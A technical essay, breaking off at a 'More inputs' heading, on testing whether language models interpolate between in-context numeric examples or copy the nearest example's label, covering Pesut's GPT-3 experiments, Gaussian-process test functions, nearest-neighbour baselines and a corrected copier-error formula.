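# Whether Language Models Interpolate Between In-Context Examples or Copy the Nearest One

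## The question and the rules a model might follow

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the internal numbers that training sets). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, described the procedure. The prompt holds some demonstrations of a task, typically 10 to 100 of them, and the model continues the text by predicting what comes next. The demonstrations may be translated words or answered questions. They may also be plain numbers, and then the task amounts to guessing a function:

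```
Input: 0, output: 70
Input: 10, output: 100
Input: 20, output: 140
Input: 18, output:
```

The first three lines are examples, each with an input and its output, called a label. The last line gives the query, an input whose output the model must supply. If the model answers 140, it has repeated the label of the closest example, at input 20. If it answers 132, which appears nowhere in the prompt, it has presumably combined at least two labels. Both answers look reasonable, and this prompt alone doesn't show which is right.

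The usual formal definition of in-context learning doesn't specify whether a model interpolates between examples or copies the nearest one. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) writes a prompt as a sequence x₁, f(x₁), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), x_query, where f is the unknown function. A model can learn a class of functions in context if its average error on the query stays below some threshold. This condition limits only the size of the error, so a rule that copies the nearest example's label can also meet it, provided the function has no sudden jumps and the examples are close enough together.

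In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task while reading the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. That question concerns the model's prior knowledge from training and is separate from whether the model copies examples. A model might recognise "points on a line" from training and still need the examples in the prompt to work out where the line lies.

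### Five rules and three examples

The simplest candidate is the nearest-neighbour rule (1-NN), which answers with the label of the example whose input is closest to the query. For query 18, the closest input is 20, so the answer is that example's label, 140. The answer stays at 140 for every query above 15 and drops to 100 just below 15, so a plot of answers against queries looks like a staircase.

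A k-NN average takes the k closest examples and returns the mean of their labels. With k = 2, the answer at 18 is (140 + 100) / 2 = 120. The example 2 away counts as much as the one 8 away. Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the two surrounding examples, so the closer one counts more. Query 18 lies eight tenths of the way from 10 to 20, so the answer lies eight tenths of the way from 100 to 140, at 132.

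The rules so far do not use the example at input 0. A global fit does, because it estimates one function from all the examples and reads the answer off that function. The most common version is the least-squares line, the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the examples. Here the line has a slope of 3.5 and passes through the mean input and mean label, (10, 103.3), so at 18 it gives 103.3 + 3.5 × 8 = 131.3. This is close to the 132 given by the line between the neighbours, but only the least-squares answer depends on the label at input 0. Lowering that label from 70 to 40 moves the least-squares answer to 133.3 and leaves the other at 132.

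The last candidate rule is to answer with the mean of all labels, 103.3, whatever the query. It matters because a model that had learned only the general size of the outputs would answer this way.

| Rule | Query 12 | Query 18 | Query 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (1-NN) | 100 | 140 | 140 |
| 2-NN average | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Line between the two surrounding examples | 108 | 132 | undefined |
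| Least-squares line | 110.3 | 131.3 | 173.3 |
| Mean of all labels | 103.3 | 103.3 | 103.3 |

Query 30 lies outside the range of the example inputs, so answering it requires extrapolation. The 1-NN rule still gives 140, as it would at query 300. Least squares gives 173.3, which is above every label in the prompt. The line between neighbours is undefined here because there is no example to the right of the query, so the rule must be extended, either by holding the last label or by continuing the last segment, which gives 180. A global fit can also be curved. The parabola through all three examples gives 131.2 at query 18 and 190 at query 30. Least squares, the extended segment and the parabola agree to within one unit at query 18 but differ by almost 17 units at query 30.

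Evidence that a model does not copy therefore settles less than it might seem to. At query 18, four of the five rules give a number that is not a label in the prompt, so a model following any of the four would show no copying there. Yet the mean of all labels does not respond to the query at all. The 2-NN average does respond, but in a jump, from 85 for queries below 10 to 120 for queries above it. Interpolation, as the word is used here, means that the answer moves gradually between the labels of the surrounding examples as the query moves between their inputs. Only the straight line and the global fit behave like that, and the global fit does so loosely: at query 10 the least-squares line gives 103.3, although the prompt has 100. (Some textbooks call the 1-NN rule "nearest-neighbour interpolation", a usage best set aside for present purposes.)

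Other rules fall in between, such as kernel smoothers, which average all the labels but give closer examples more weight. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) tested a similar rule that weights the three closest labels by the inverse square of their distance. In the worked case, this rule would give 136.9 at query 18. The paper compared the answers from this rule, a plain 3-NN average and several kinds of linear regression with those of a small transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. It measured each rule's distance from the network's answers, not from the true values. Least squares had a squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples, while the nearest-neighbour rules fitted considerably less well. But the network had been trained only on linear functions, so its agreement with a linear rule is weak evidence about a model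 trained on text, which may never have needed to fit a line.

### Pesut's experiments with GPT-3

For general language models, the question goes back at least to 2022, when Lovre Pesut ran informal experiments on GPT-3. The first used the Iris data, a table of 150 flowers from three species with four measurements each. Because the table is widely available online, Pesut disguised it by multiplying each measurement by 14, adding 6 and rounding to a whole number. The prompt gave the measurements of 75 flowers, each labeled with a number for its species, and GPT-3 had to classify the other 75.

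Over five random splits, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, got 95.73% right. A 5-NN classifier, which picks the most common class among the five closest examples, scored the same. Logistic regression, a standard method that separates classes with straight boundaries, scored 96.26%, which is two more flowers correct than GPT-3 out of 375 (five splits of 75). The smallest of the four GPT-3 models that Pesut tested, with 350 million parameters, scored 89.86%.

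Pesut then made up nine problems with two classes of points in the plane, giving 50 examples in each prompt and drawing every problem three times. Here the methods came apart:

| Method | Iris | Average of nine synthetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| 5-NN | 95.73% | 81.78% |
| Logistic regression | 96.26% | 62.34% |
| GPT-3, largest model | 95.73% | 75.93% |

One of the nine was a version of the "exclusive or" problem, in which no straight line can separate the classes. Logistic regression scored 47.78%, no better than chance, while 5-NN scored 90% and GPT-3 scored 70%. On that problem at least, GPT-3 cannot have been fitting a single straight boundary. This does not show that it was classifying by nearest neighbours, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy while misclassifying different points. Pesut also discouraged readers from inferring much about the mechanism from these scores.

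More fundamentally, classification cannot show whether a model copies labels or interpolates between them. The labels are names of classes, and no species lies between species 1 and species 2, so every correct answer repeats a label from the prompt, whatever rule produced it. Classification can still distinguish nearest-neighbour methods from others by where their boundaries between classes fall, and researchers still use it for this. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) ask whether language models classifying text behave more like k-NN or more like classifiers trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction that also trains neural networks.

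Pesut also tested whether GPT-3 was using the sizes of the numbers. Pesut replaced every digit with a letter, using one fixed random mapping, and ran the nine problems again. The average score fell from 75.93% to about 59%, or to 62% with spaces between the letters. The substitution keeps every exact match between symbols but hides the order and spacing of the numbers. Pesut had also written a crude classifier that only checks whether tens digits match, and it averaged 67.03%. That classifier would score the same on letters as on digits. GPT-3 beat it on digits but not on letters, which suggests that the model used some information about numerical size. This is evidence against pure symbol matching, but not against the 1-NN rule, which needs that information to find the closest example.

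The regression experiments bear more directly on copying. Pesut gave GPT-3 noisy points from functions of one variable and plotted its predictions. Given 15 examples from y = −22x + 45, with a noise standard deviation of 100, the model continued the downward trend at two points in a region with no examples. In a second trial, on y = 24x + 95, the example inputs ran from 30 to 70 and the queries from 0 to 100. The predictions were reasonable but worsened with distance from the examples. On the quadratic y = x² − 88x + 3, GPT-3 did fairly well inside the range of the examples and badly outside it, while on y = −5x² + 35x + 201 it did well in both.

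A 1-NN rule would have predicted a constant value beyond the last example, so copying is hard to reconcile with the successful trials. But the evidence is only a handful of plots, which show the single most probable answer per query and include no nearest-neighbour baseline. Pesut thought that failures might be over-represented among the cases shown and asked for more systematic work. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2023), which cites Pesut's experiments, presented similar prompts as readings from a machine. It found that GPT-3 matched a Bayesian linear regression on noisy lines, although the prompt did not mention lines. *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) later reported that Claude 3 beat k-NN, among other methods, on a difficult non-linear dataset.

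An early commenter on Pesut's results favored the copying explanation and cited Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studies small circuits inside transformers that find an earlier occurrence of the current piece of text and promote whatever came after it. The commenter reasoned that if such circuits drive most in-context learning, the mechanism is "not unlike kNN", and one could look for it inside an open model. Olsson and colleagues also write of "in-context nearest neighbors". The suggestion is still a good one, but the step from induction heads to copying is less secure now that *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) has identified smoothing mechanisms in transformers trained on random symbol sequences.

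### Test functions of known smoothness

Pesut picked the test functions by hand, and the choice affects the results. Copying does well on a gently sloping function because the closest label is nearly right. No rule in the table predicts a function well if it swings up and down several times between one example and the next. A fair comparison of a model with a copier needs many functions whose smoothness is known in advance, and a Gaussian process (GP) can supply them.

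Rasmussen (2023), in *Gaussian Processes*, a set of lecture slides, defines a GP as a probability distribution over functions. One draw from an ordinary bell curve yields a number, whereas one draw from a GP yields a whole curve. The value at each input is a random number with its own bell curve, and a covariance function, or kernel, ties these numbers together so that nearby inputs tend to have similar values. In a common version, the correlation between the values at two inputs a distance d apart is

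exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which values stay strongly related. Query 18 and the example at 20 are 2 apart. With a length scale of 8 their values have a correlation of 0.97, and the closest label is an excellent guide. With a length scale of 1 the correlation is 0.14, and the closest label is hardly a guide at all. Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction to Gaussian Processes*, a textbook chapter, presents this directness as the attraction of the method: one specifies how quickly the functions vary, instead of estimating a mass of parameters that nobody can interpret.

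The form of the kernel matters as well as its length scale. The formula above, the squared exponential kernel, produces very smooth curves. The Matérn ½ kernel produces curves so jagged that they have no definite slope anywhere. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, draw test functions from both and put the question in its current form. They compare a model's error with the expected errors of a 1-NN rule, which represents copying, and GP regression, which represents the best one could hope to do.

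GP regression can play that second role because the process that generates the functions also implies a best prediction for them. It averages the curves that remain plausible given the examples. Applied to the three examples, with no noise and with the labels measured from their mean, a squared exponential GP with a length scale of 8 predicts 136.4 at query 18. With a length scale of 1, the prediction falls to 108.3, closer to the mean, because even the nearest example has little bearing on the query. At query 30, the GP with a length scale of 8 also moves back towards the mean and predicts about 122, which is lower than the copier's 140 and far below the least-squares line's 173.3. For functions of this kind, the best prediction at that query does not continue the trend, because three examples carry little information about an input 10 units past the last of them.

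## Setting up the test and working out a copier's error

To test whether a model copies, a researcher has to choose functions, write a prompt, decide how to read the answer, and calculate the error a copier would make on the same queries. Several of these choices can change the conclusion. Akata and colleagues document their choices in detail, including the wording of the prompts, but their formula for the copier's error needs a correction.

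### Functions, noise and examples

The functions should be new to the model. Otherwise a good answer may come from memory and would not show how the model uses the examples. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, checked for this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They took well-known tables, removed every row of one class from the prompt and asked the model to classify the removed rows. A method that learns only from the prompt must score zero on this test, because it has never seen the missing class. The model recovered the original labels almost perfectly for two tables, including Iris, the flower data that Pesut had disguised.

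Famous formulas carry the same risk. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) had models search for the lowest point of standard test functions, and the models could give the exact optimum on two of them. As a control, the paper also used disguised versions, with inputs remapped and outputs stretched and shifted.

Functions drawn from a GP avoid this problem, because each draw is a new curve. Akata and colleagues sampled 200 functions from each of four kernels: the squared exponential and the Matérn ½, each with a length scale of 1 or 8. The inputs were random numbers between 0 and 29. The test excludes periodic functions, which ordinary kernels describe poorly.

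They then added noise to every label, with a variance of 0.001, the same as the variance of the functions themselves, and scored each answer against the noisy value. No predictor can therefore get its average error below about 0.025, even if it uses the exact function. Noise adds to a copier's error twice, because the label it repeats and the value it is scored against each contain separate noise.

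A copier's error falls as the prompt gains examples, because the nearest example gets closer. Akata and colleagues used between 0 and 49 examples and plotted the error at each number. Three of the same researchers had gone up to 199 in an earlier experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Are Good In-Context Function Learners* (Voudouris, Akata and Schulz, 2025). They varied the smoothness of the functions and the amount of noise, but compared the models only with a theoretical lower bound. Because they didn't estimate a copier's error, their experiment could show that the models learned something but not that they did better than copying.

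A model that always repeats the last label will look like a nearest-neighbour copier if the last example is also the nearest. This happens in the three-line prompt with inputs 0, 10 and 20, where the example closest to query 18, labelled 140, is also the last in the list. Shuffling the examples separates the last from the nearest. Vacareanu and colleagues included "repeat the last label" among their baselines, along with the mean of all labels and a label picked at random. Presentation may matter in other ways too. Akata and colleagues cite *Learning vs Retrieval* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2025) for the finding that performance depends strongly on presentation.

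Some researchers put many queries into one prompt to save money. This could hurt performance, because the model must produce all the answers in one pass. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested for this by splitting their queries into two or four separate calls, and the average score barely changed (0.422 for the full set, 0.412 for halves and 0.407 for quarters).

Rounding also seems to do little harm to accuracy. Garnelo and Czarnecki found no difference between inputs with one, four and eight decimal places, and Vacareanu and colleagues, who rounded inputs to two decimals, found that their results held without rounding. Rounding the labels is riskier if the aim is to detect copies. With Akata and colleagues' stated variances, about 95% of labels fall between −0.09 and 0.09. That range has only 19 possible values at two decimals, and a prompt with 49 examples would contain most of them, so an interpolated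 answer would often match a label by chance.

### Wording and decoding

In their one-dimensional prompt, Akata and colleagues tell the model that it is "a number predictor" and warn that "there may be noise in the true prediction". The warning hints against copying because it implies that any single label may be off. For functions of several variables, they call the model "a function approximator" instead, so differences in results between one dimension and several could come partly from the wording. In both prompts, they ask for the number "and only that". Vacareanu and colleagues added a similar instruction after noticing that some models gave explanations before answering.

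The output also depends on decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into text. Vacareanu and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the model always picks the most probable next token (a word, a piece of a word or a group of digits). Garnelo and Czarnecki used the default settings, under which the model picks tokens partly at random. Suppose a model puts 40% of its probability on the nearest label and spreads the other 60% thinly over many values between the neighbours. At temperature 0 it may look like a pure copier, but in repeated samples it copies four times in ten. To detect such a mixture, a tester has to sample several answers per query.

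### Direct answers, reasoning and code

Akata et al. and Vacareanu et al. asked models for only a number. Many models can also write out intermediate steps first or run code, which changes what the test measures. Garnelo and Czarnecki wanted to measure the model, so they exclude tools and supporting software because anything of that kind "measures the harness".

The difference is large for arithmetic. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), almost all models compared and sorted numbers perfectly and were excellent at addition and averages. Models that answered without reasoning did very poorly at multiplication and division. Scores on those tasks improved only when models could reason at length, which took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation.

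Finding the nearest example takes only subtraction and comparison, while fitting a straight line between two examples also takes a multiplication and a division. A model that must answer immediately may therefore copy the nearest label or average crudely, even though it could fit the line if it wrote out the steps. This is uncertain because a network might blend labels internally without doing anything like written arithmetic.

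A model that is allowed to reason can carry out a fit explicitly. Two theoretical papers study this in simplified settings. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a model that estimates the weights of a linear regression from the examples and then refines the estimate step by step. In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026), the training data contain the successive estimates that gradient descent produces, starting from zero, and the trained model repeats that procedure on new tasks. A model that reasons this way ends up with a global fit, regardless of what it would have answered in one step.

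The test has to rely on the model's answers, because a model that claims to have interpolated may have done something else. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens carry intermediate results from one round of computation to the next, and that their English text is not a faithful explanation. Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude Opus 4.6 to state its rule on 20 classification tasks in the plane. In 14 of them the stated rule did not match the data, though in four of those 14 the model's predictions largely did.

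Several tests from 2026 do allow reasoning or code, though on somewhat different tasks. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) had models forecast experimental results at different levels of reasoning effort and measured R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for. R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest level to 0.49 at the highest for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 0.28 to 0.38 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It barely changed for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Those forecasts draw heavily on prior knowledge, so it is hard to say how much extra reasoning would help with plain number pairs.

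*From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) comes closer to function learning. Over many rounds, a Claude agent proposed corrections to a linear model of data from an invented function of six variables. R² on new data rose from 0.370 to 0.914, compared with 0.787 for XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. In one run, the agent found the exact shape of a hidden interaction between two variables. *Programmatic Context Augmentation for LLM-based Symbolic Regression* (2026) also has models search for a formula. On one set of problems, its normalised error was 0.067, compared with 0.23 for an earlier method.

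In both cases the prediction comes from a formula the system wrote down. The low error shows that a model with such support can fit functions, which is a different ability from interpolating while reading a prompt. If models may run code, whether they copy depends on the code they write, which could call a ready-made nearest-neighbour routine. *TopBench* (2026), a benchmark for prediction from tables, records how often models call machine-learning libraries and which algorithm each model picks most often.

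The cleanest test would run the same GP prompts twice, once asking for a bare answer and once asking for reasoning as well, and report the results separately. The tester would also have to check that the models followed these instructions. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found that Qwen3 models sometimes skipped the reasoning step despite the prompt, and sometimes used up their 1,024 tokens without giving an answer.

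### Which example is nearest?

The "nearest" example is normally the one whose input is numerically closest to the query. But a language model receives numbers as text, so it could use another measure of closeness, such as edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one string into another. With examples at 0, 10 and 20, the query 18 is one replacement away from 10 and two away from 20, so a copier that uses edit distance outputs 100, the answer for 10. A tester who looks only for 140, the answer for 20, would wrongly conclude that the model does not copy the nearest example.

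A third option is to measure distance on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of differences. For the query 14.5, the closest input is 10 by difference but 20 by ratio, since 20/14.5 is about 1.38 and 14.5/10 is 1.45.

Language models seem to judge how similar two numbers are by a mixture of logarithmic distance and edit distance. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Logarithmic distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone about 21%, and the two together 73%. Replacing logarithmic distance with the plain numerical difference lowered the combined figure to 57%.

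Writing each number in the prompt inside "int()", the programming notation for a whole number, lowered the share that edit distance explained to about 16%, so the digits still had some influence. Writing each number inside "str()", the notation for text, raised the share to about 31%.

To see whether this affects decisions, Marjieh and colleagues described a chemist who needs a concentration of 785 parts per million and can choose between test tubes with 685 and 791. The right choice is 791, but 685 shares more digits with the target. With three-digit numbers, Llama-3.1-8b chose the wrong tube 36.86% of the time and GPT-4o 0.02% of the time. With five digits, these rates rose to 47.03% and 0.41%. The six models tested varied widely, and none was a reasoning model. On this evidence, confusing digits with quantities is a serious concern for small models and a minor one for GPT-4o.

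In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear readouts on the internal states of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The readouts recovered the logarithm of a number's size, with a typical error of about 2.3% in the number itself on artificial prompts. This fits the finding that a logarithmic scale describes similarity ratings better than a linear one. It also agrees with Pesut's letter substitution, which suggested that GPT-3 made some use of numerical size.

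Even when a model represented a number's size, it could not always use it. The models were always right when comparing numbers in the same notation, but only 50 to 70% of the time when one number was in scientific notation and the other was not. Chance is 50%. A prompt should therefore use one notation throughout. Software that prints very small numbers in scientific notation can mix the two without anyone noticing.

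When inputs have several features, which example is nearest also depends on how the features are scaled. Friedman #2, one of the functions that Vacareanu and colleagues used, depends mainly on the product of two features, x₂ and x₃. x₂ runs from about 126 to 1,759, and x₃ runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the query has x₂ = 1,000 and x₃ = 0.9, so the product is 900. Example A has 1,010 and 0.1 (product 101), while example B has 1,050 and 0.9 (product 945). On the raw numbers, A is closer to the query because it differs by only 10 in x₂, while B differs by 50, and A's difference of 0.8 in x₃ adds almost nothing to its distance. After each feature is divided by its range, B is much closer, and its product is nearly the same as the query's.

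Vacareanu and colleagues ran k-NN with a standard library's default settings, which do not rescale features, so Claude 3's win over k-NN on this dataset is less impressive than it seems. Garnelo and Czarnecki did rescale the features for methods that depend on scale.

The test can mislead if the copier and the tester use different distances. If the copier's distance suits the function less well than the tester's, as edit distance usually would, its error will be higher than the 1-NN baseline and it will look like a poor learner. A copier with a better-suited distance can beat the baseline and be mistaken for a model that generalises. Testers can guard against this by computing the 1-NN error under several distances.

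### The expected error of a copier

For GP functions of one variable, a tester can calculate the 1-NN error without running anything. Akata and colleagues do so in three steps. They assume the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and L, where L is 29 in their test. They use n for the total number of inputs, including the query, so the prompt holds n − 1 examples.

The derivation starts from a query whose nearest example lies at a known distance d. The copier's error is the difference between two noisy labels. The function contributes σ_f² to the variance of each label and the noise contributes σ_ε². For the difference, the two labels' variances add up, minus twice the covariance k(d) between the function's values at the two inputs:

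V(d) = 2σ_f² + 2σ_ε² − 2k(d)

At distance zero, k(d) equals σ_f² and only the noise remains, so V(0) = 2σ_ε². Far from any example, k(d) is practically zero and V(d) approaches 2σ_f² + 2σ_ε². Since the error follows a bell curve centred on zero, its average size is its standard deviation times √(2/π), or about 0.80:

expected error at distance d = √(2/π) · √V(d)

If both variances are 0.001, the kernel is squared exponential with a length scale of 1, and the example is 2 units away, then k(d) is 0.000135 and V(d) is 0.00373. The expected error is then 0.049. With a length scale of 8, the expected error would be 0.036, because the function hardly changes over 2 units.

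The next step is to find out how far away the nearest example tends to be. An example lies within d of the query if it falls in a window of width 2d around it, which happens with probability 2d/L. The chance that all n − 1 examples miss the window is (1 − 2d/L)ⁿ⁻¹. Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability that the nearest example is at most d away, and differentiating gives the density:

p(d) = (2(n − 1)/L) · (1 − 2d/L)ⁿ⁻², for d between 0 and L/2

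The mean of this distribution is L/(2n). The nearest example is on average 0.29 units from the query when there are 49 examples, and 2.9 units away when there are four.

Finally, the expected error overall is the error at each distance, averaged over the density:

E|ε| = √(2/π) · ∫ √V(d) · p(d) dd, from 0 to L/2

The paper's preprint has V(d) in this integral, in both the main text and the supplement, but it should be √V(d), as in the supplement's expression for the error at a given distance. V(d) is a variance, so it has the squared units of the label, while an absolute error has the same units as the label.

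The slip matters for anyone who reuses the formula. With the stated variances, V(d) lies between 0.002 and 0.004, so the printed integral can never exceed 0.0032. That is about an eighth of the 0.025 that the noise alone imposes on a perfect predictor. With the root restored, the copier's error lies between 0.036 and 0.050. Evaluating the corrected integral for the four kernels gives these values:

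| Kernel | Length scale | 4 examples | 49 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 8 | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| Squared exponential | 1 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| Matérn ½ | 8 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| Matérn ½ | 1 | 0.047 | 0.039 |

The curves in the paper may still be correct. No model could get below a baseline computed from the printed formula and the stated variances, yet Akata and colleagues report errors well below their baseline. They may well have left out the root only when writing up the formula.

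The preprint gives the squared exponential kernel with 2ℓ in the denominator, while the table above uses the usual 2ℓ². The two forms are identical at a length scale of 1, but the difference matters to anyone rebuilding the test at other length scales. At 8, the preprint's form produces functions that vary as quickly as those the usual form produces at about 2.8.

The corrected formula is still an approximation. It assumes every query has room on both sides, but a query close to 0 or 29 has examples on one side only, so its nearest example tends to be farther away. The true average distance is therefore larger than the formula gives, by a third with one example, 17% with four and 2% with 49. This makes the baseline harder for the model under test to beat, because a real copier would do slightly worse than the baseline.

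The derivation also holds only for one input variable, whereas Akata and colleagues tested functions of up to four. With more variables, the window around the query becomes a disc, a ball or a four-dimensional ball, and the examples quickly become sparser. If each of four variables runs from 0 to 29, the nearest of 49 examples is typically about 7 units away, compared with 0.29 on a line. Copying is therefore a much worse strategy with more variables, and calculating its error requires a different formula.

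Lastly, the baseline is an expected value, while the model's error is an average over 200 functions. Chance would move a copier's average on 200 functions by about 5% in a typical run. Running the 1-NN rule on the model's own prompts would remove much of this uncertainty, since an unlucky draw of noise in the target would raise both errors. It would also account for the edges and work in any number of dimensions. Akata and colleagues did run their other baseline, GP regression, on the same data.

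### Why beating the copier is a low bar

A model can score better than the 1-NN rule without interpolating. Suppose the function is nearly flat around the query, so that nearby labels differ only because of noise, which has variance σ² in each label. A copier's error then has variance 2σ², half from the copied label and half from the target. Averaging the five nearest labels cuts the prediction's noise variance to σ²/5, so the total falls to 1.2σ². Average error is proportional to the square root of the variance, and √(1.2/2) is 0.77, so the 5-NN average has about 23% less error than the copier. With the stated variances, the error is 0.028 instead of 0.036, close to the floor of 0.025.

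The flatness condition holds for some of the test functions. With 49 examples, the fifth-nearest input is on average about 1.5 units from the query. For the squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 8, function values at inputs that far apart have a correlation of 0.98. With a length scale of 1, the correlation is only about 0.35, so averaging five labels would blur real changes in the function.

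But the 5-NN average does not interpolate, because it changes in jumps, as the 2-NN average does. A fairer baseline would therefore include some averaging. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026), which trains transformers from scratch on linear regression and other tasks, uses the mean of the three nearest labels as a baseline. Where the function is flat and the labels are noisy, that mean already has 18% less error than copying the nearest label.

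An even cruder rule, predicting 0 for every query, can beat copying. Because the GP functions have a mean of zero, this rule's error has a variance of σ_f² + σ_ε². Copying has a lower error variance, V(d), only when the correlation between the function's values at the query and at the nearest example exceeds (1 + σ_ε²/σ_f²)/2. Without noise, this threshold is one half. When the two variances are equal, as Akata and colleagues state, the threshold is 1, so copying is not better at any distance. Always predicting 0 would then give an average error of 0.036, as good as copying an example right next to the query. A model isn't given the true mean, but the mean of 49 labels would usually be close enough.

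The actual data may have been less noisy than this, relative to how much the functions vary. In their training experiments, Akata and colleagues cap the penalty for a bad answer at −10, which they describe as ten times the range of possible outputs. That implies a range of about 1, whereas the stated variances would put nearly all labels between −0.13 and 0.13. If the functions varied that much more while the noise stayed at 0.001, always answering 0 would be a poor strategy, and the 1-NN rule would be a harder baseline to beat wherever examples are close together. Testing the mean of the labels as another baseline on the same prompts would show which case applies.

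## Measured errors against the nearest-neighbour baseline

On functions of one variable, several language models make smaller errors than they would by copying the nearest example's label. On functions of more variables, the result depends on the model, the noise and the kind of function, and in some conditions copying would have produced smaller errors. Most of this evidence comes from open models of moderate size. The closed models that researchers have compared with nearest-neighbour rules on regression date from 2024.

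### One input

Akata and colleagues tested three Qwen-3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, each compressed to 4 bits per weight to run faster. On one-variable functions, the models' errors were well below those of the 1-NN baseline and generally approached those of GP regression as the prompt included more examples. The two larger models did noticeably better than the smallest but did not differ significantly from each other. Akata and colleagues see a hint of a logarithmic scaling law in these results, but acknowledge that three sizes are too few to confirm one.

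These errors appear only in a plot, but the stated variances show how much any method could improve on copying. On the smoothest kernel with 49 examples, copying the nearest label has an expected error of 0.036, and a GP given the correct kernel and noise level would average about 0.026. The best possible method is therefore only about 0.01 better than copying, and averaging the five nearest labels achieves most of that improvement.

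The result also doesn't hold for every model family. In the supplement, Gemma-3 models did fairly well, but the only Llama model to beat the 1-NN baseline was the 70-billion-parameter one, and only occasionally. Both Mistral models did very poorly, and the 24-billion-parameter model was much worse than the 7-billion-parameter one. Llama-3.2-3B had average errors consistently above 1, on a task where nearly all labels should lie between −0.13 and 0.13.

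A model that always copied the nearest label would match the 1-NN error, so a model with much higher error must be doing something other than copying, such as producing numbers of the wrong size. A few such answers can greatly raise the mean error. If a model misses by 5 on one function out of 200, that answer alone adds 0.025 to its mean error, as much as all the noise does. Reporting the median error as well would show whether a poor model is inaccurate in general or only occasionally.

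*Conditional Conformal Prediction for In-Context Learning* (Lin, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested seven open models with 0.6 billion to about 123 billion parameters. Four were Qwen3 models of different sizes, and the others were Nemotron-120B, Mistral-Large and Phi-4-mini. The models answered directly, at temperature 0, on four kinds of function: linear, quadratic, small neural networks and decision trees. Each condition had 200 prompts. Lin also applied two baselines, the 1-NN rule and the mean of the labels, to the same examples, so the baseline errors do not have to be calculated from a formula.

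Lin reports root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large errors more weight than a plain average does. The label noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, so no method can be expected to get an RMSE below 0.1. With one input, the best models came close to that limit. On linear functions, Qwen3-32B reached about 0.15 and the smallest Qwen3 model about 0.5.

The linear task with one input is easier than it sounds, however. Lin scales the weights of each linear function so that their squares sum to 1, so a single weight must be 1 or −1, and the right answer is either the query's own number or its negative. A model can therefore reach the noise floor by repeating the query with the right sign, without estimating a slope.

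Vacareanu and colleagues provide cleaner evidence. They invented a wavy function of one variable, y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100), with x between 0 and 100, and put 50 examples in the prompt. Eight of the ten best methods on this function were language models, and the open model DBRX beat all the traditional methods, including k-NN. The labels contained no noise, so the language models can't have done better just by averaging out noise.

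In one example from this test, Claude 3 Opus was asked for only a number and answered 30.91 for a query of 31.34, where the true value was 30.86. The curve rises by about 2 for each unit of x there, so the nearest label would be that accurate only if its input were within about 0.025 of the query. With 50 random inputs, the chance of that is roughly 2.5%. When Claude 3 Opus was allowed to explain its answer, it fitted a straight line with the wrong coefficients and answered 40.69. The accurate answer could be luck, but the ranking is based on 100 random draws of the data.

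### Scores below the GP "lower bound"

On the kernels with a short length scale, Qwen-3 models had lower errors than GP regression when the prompt contained only a few examples, even though Akata and colleagues treat GP regression's error as a lower bound.

No method can beat, on average, a GP with the correct kernel, length scale and both variances. Its predictive distribution is normal, and the mean of a normal distribution minimises both expected absolute error and expected squared error, so the choice of error measure cannot explain the result. Either the models did better by chance on these 200 functions, or the GP in the comparison was not the ideal one.

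The differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. When a function has a short length scale and the prompt holds few examples, the nearest example is usually too far from the query to be informative. The ideal GP then predicts a value close to 0, the mean of all the functions. A model that also predicts small values will score nearly the same, and either could have the lower error on a sample of 200 functions.

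The other explanation depends on how Akata and colleagues set up the GP, which they describe only as trained on the same data as the language models. GP regression software often estimates the length scale from the examples, and with only two or three, the estimate can be badly wrong. If the prompt holds one example, the true length scale is 1, and the GP uses a very long one, it will predict half of that example's label for every query. With the stated variances, its expected error is 0.040, compared with 0.036 for always answering 0.

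A wrong variance could do similar damage. In a separate analysis of the models' answers, Akata and colleagues used GPs with a function variance of 1, although the functions had a variance of 0.001. If the baseline had the same setting, it would attribute nearly all the scatter in the labels to the function and so fit the noise.

The GP curve is therefore best read as showing how well a strong competing method performs. Akata and colleagues take the low errors as a sign that the models can fit complex functions. The cases where a model beats the GP only weakly support that, because they occur where the examples give the least information about the function and a cautious guess near the mean is hard to improve on.

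### More inputs

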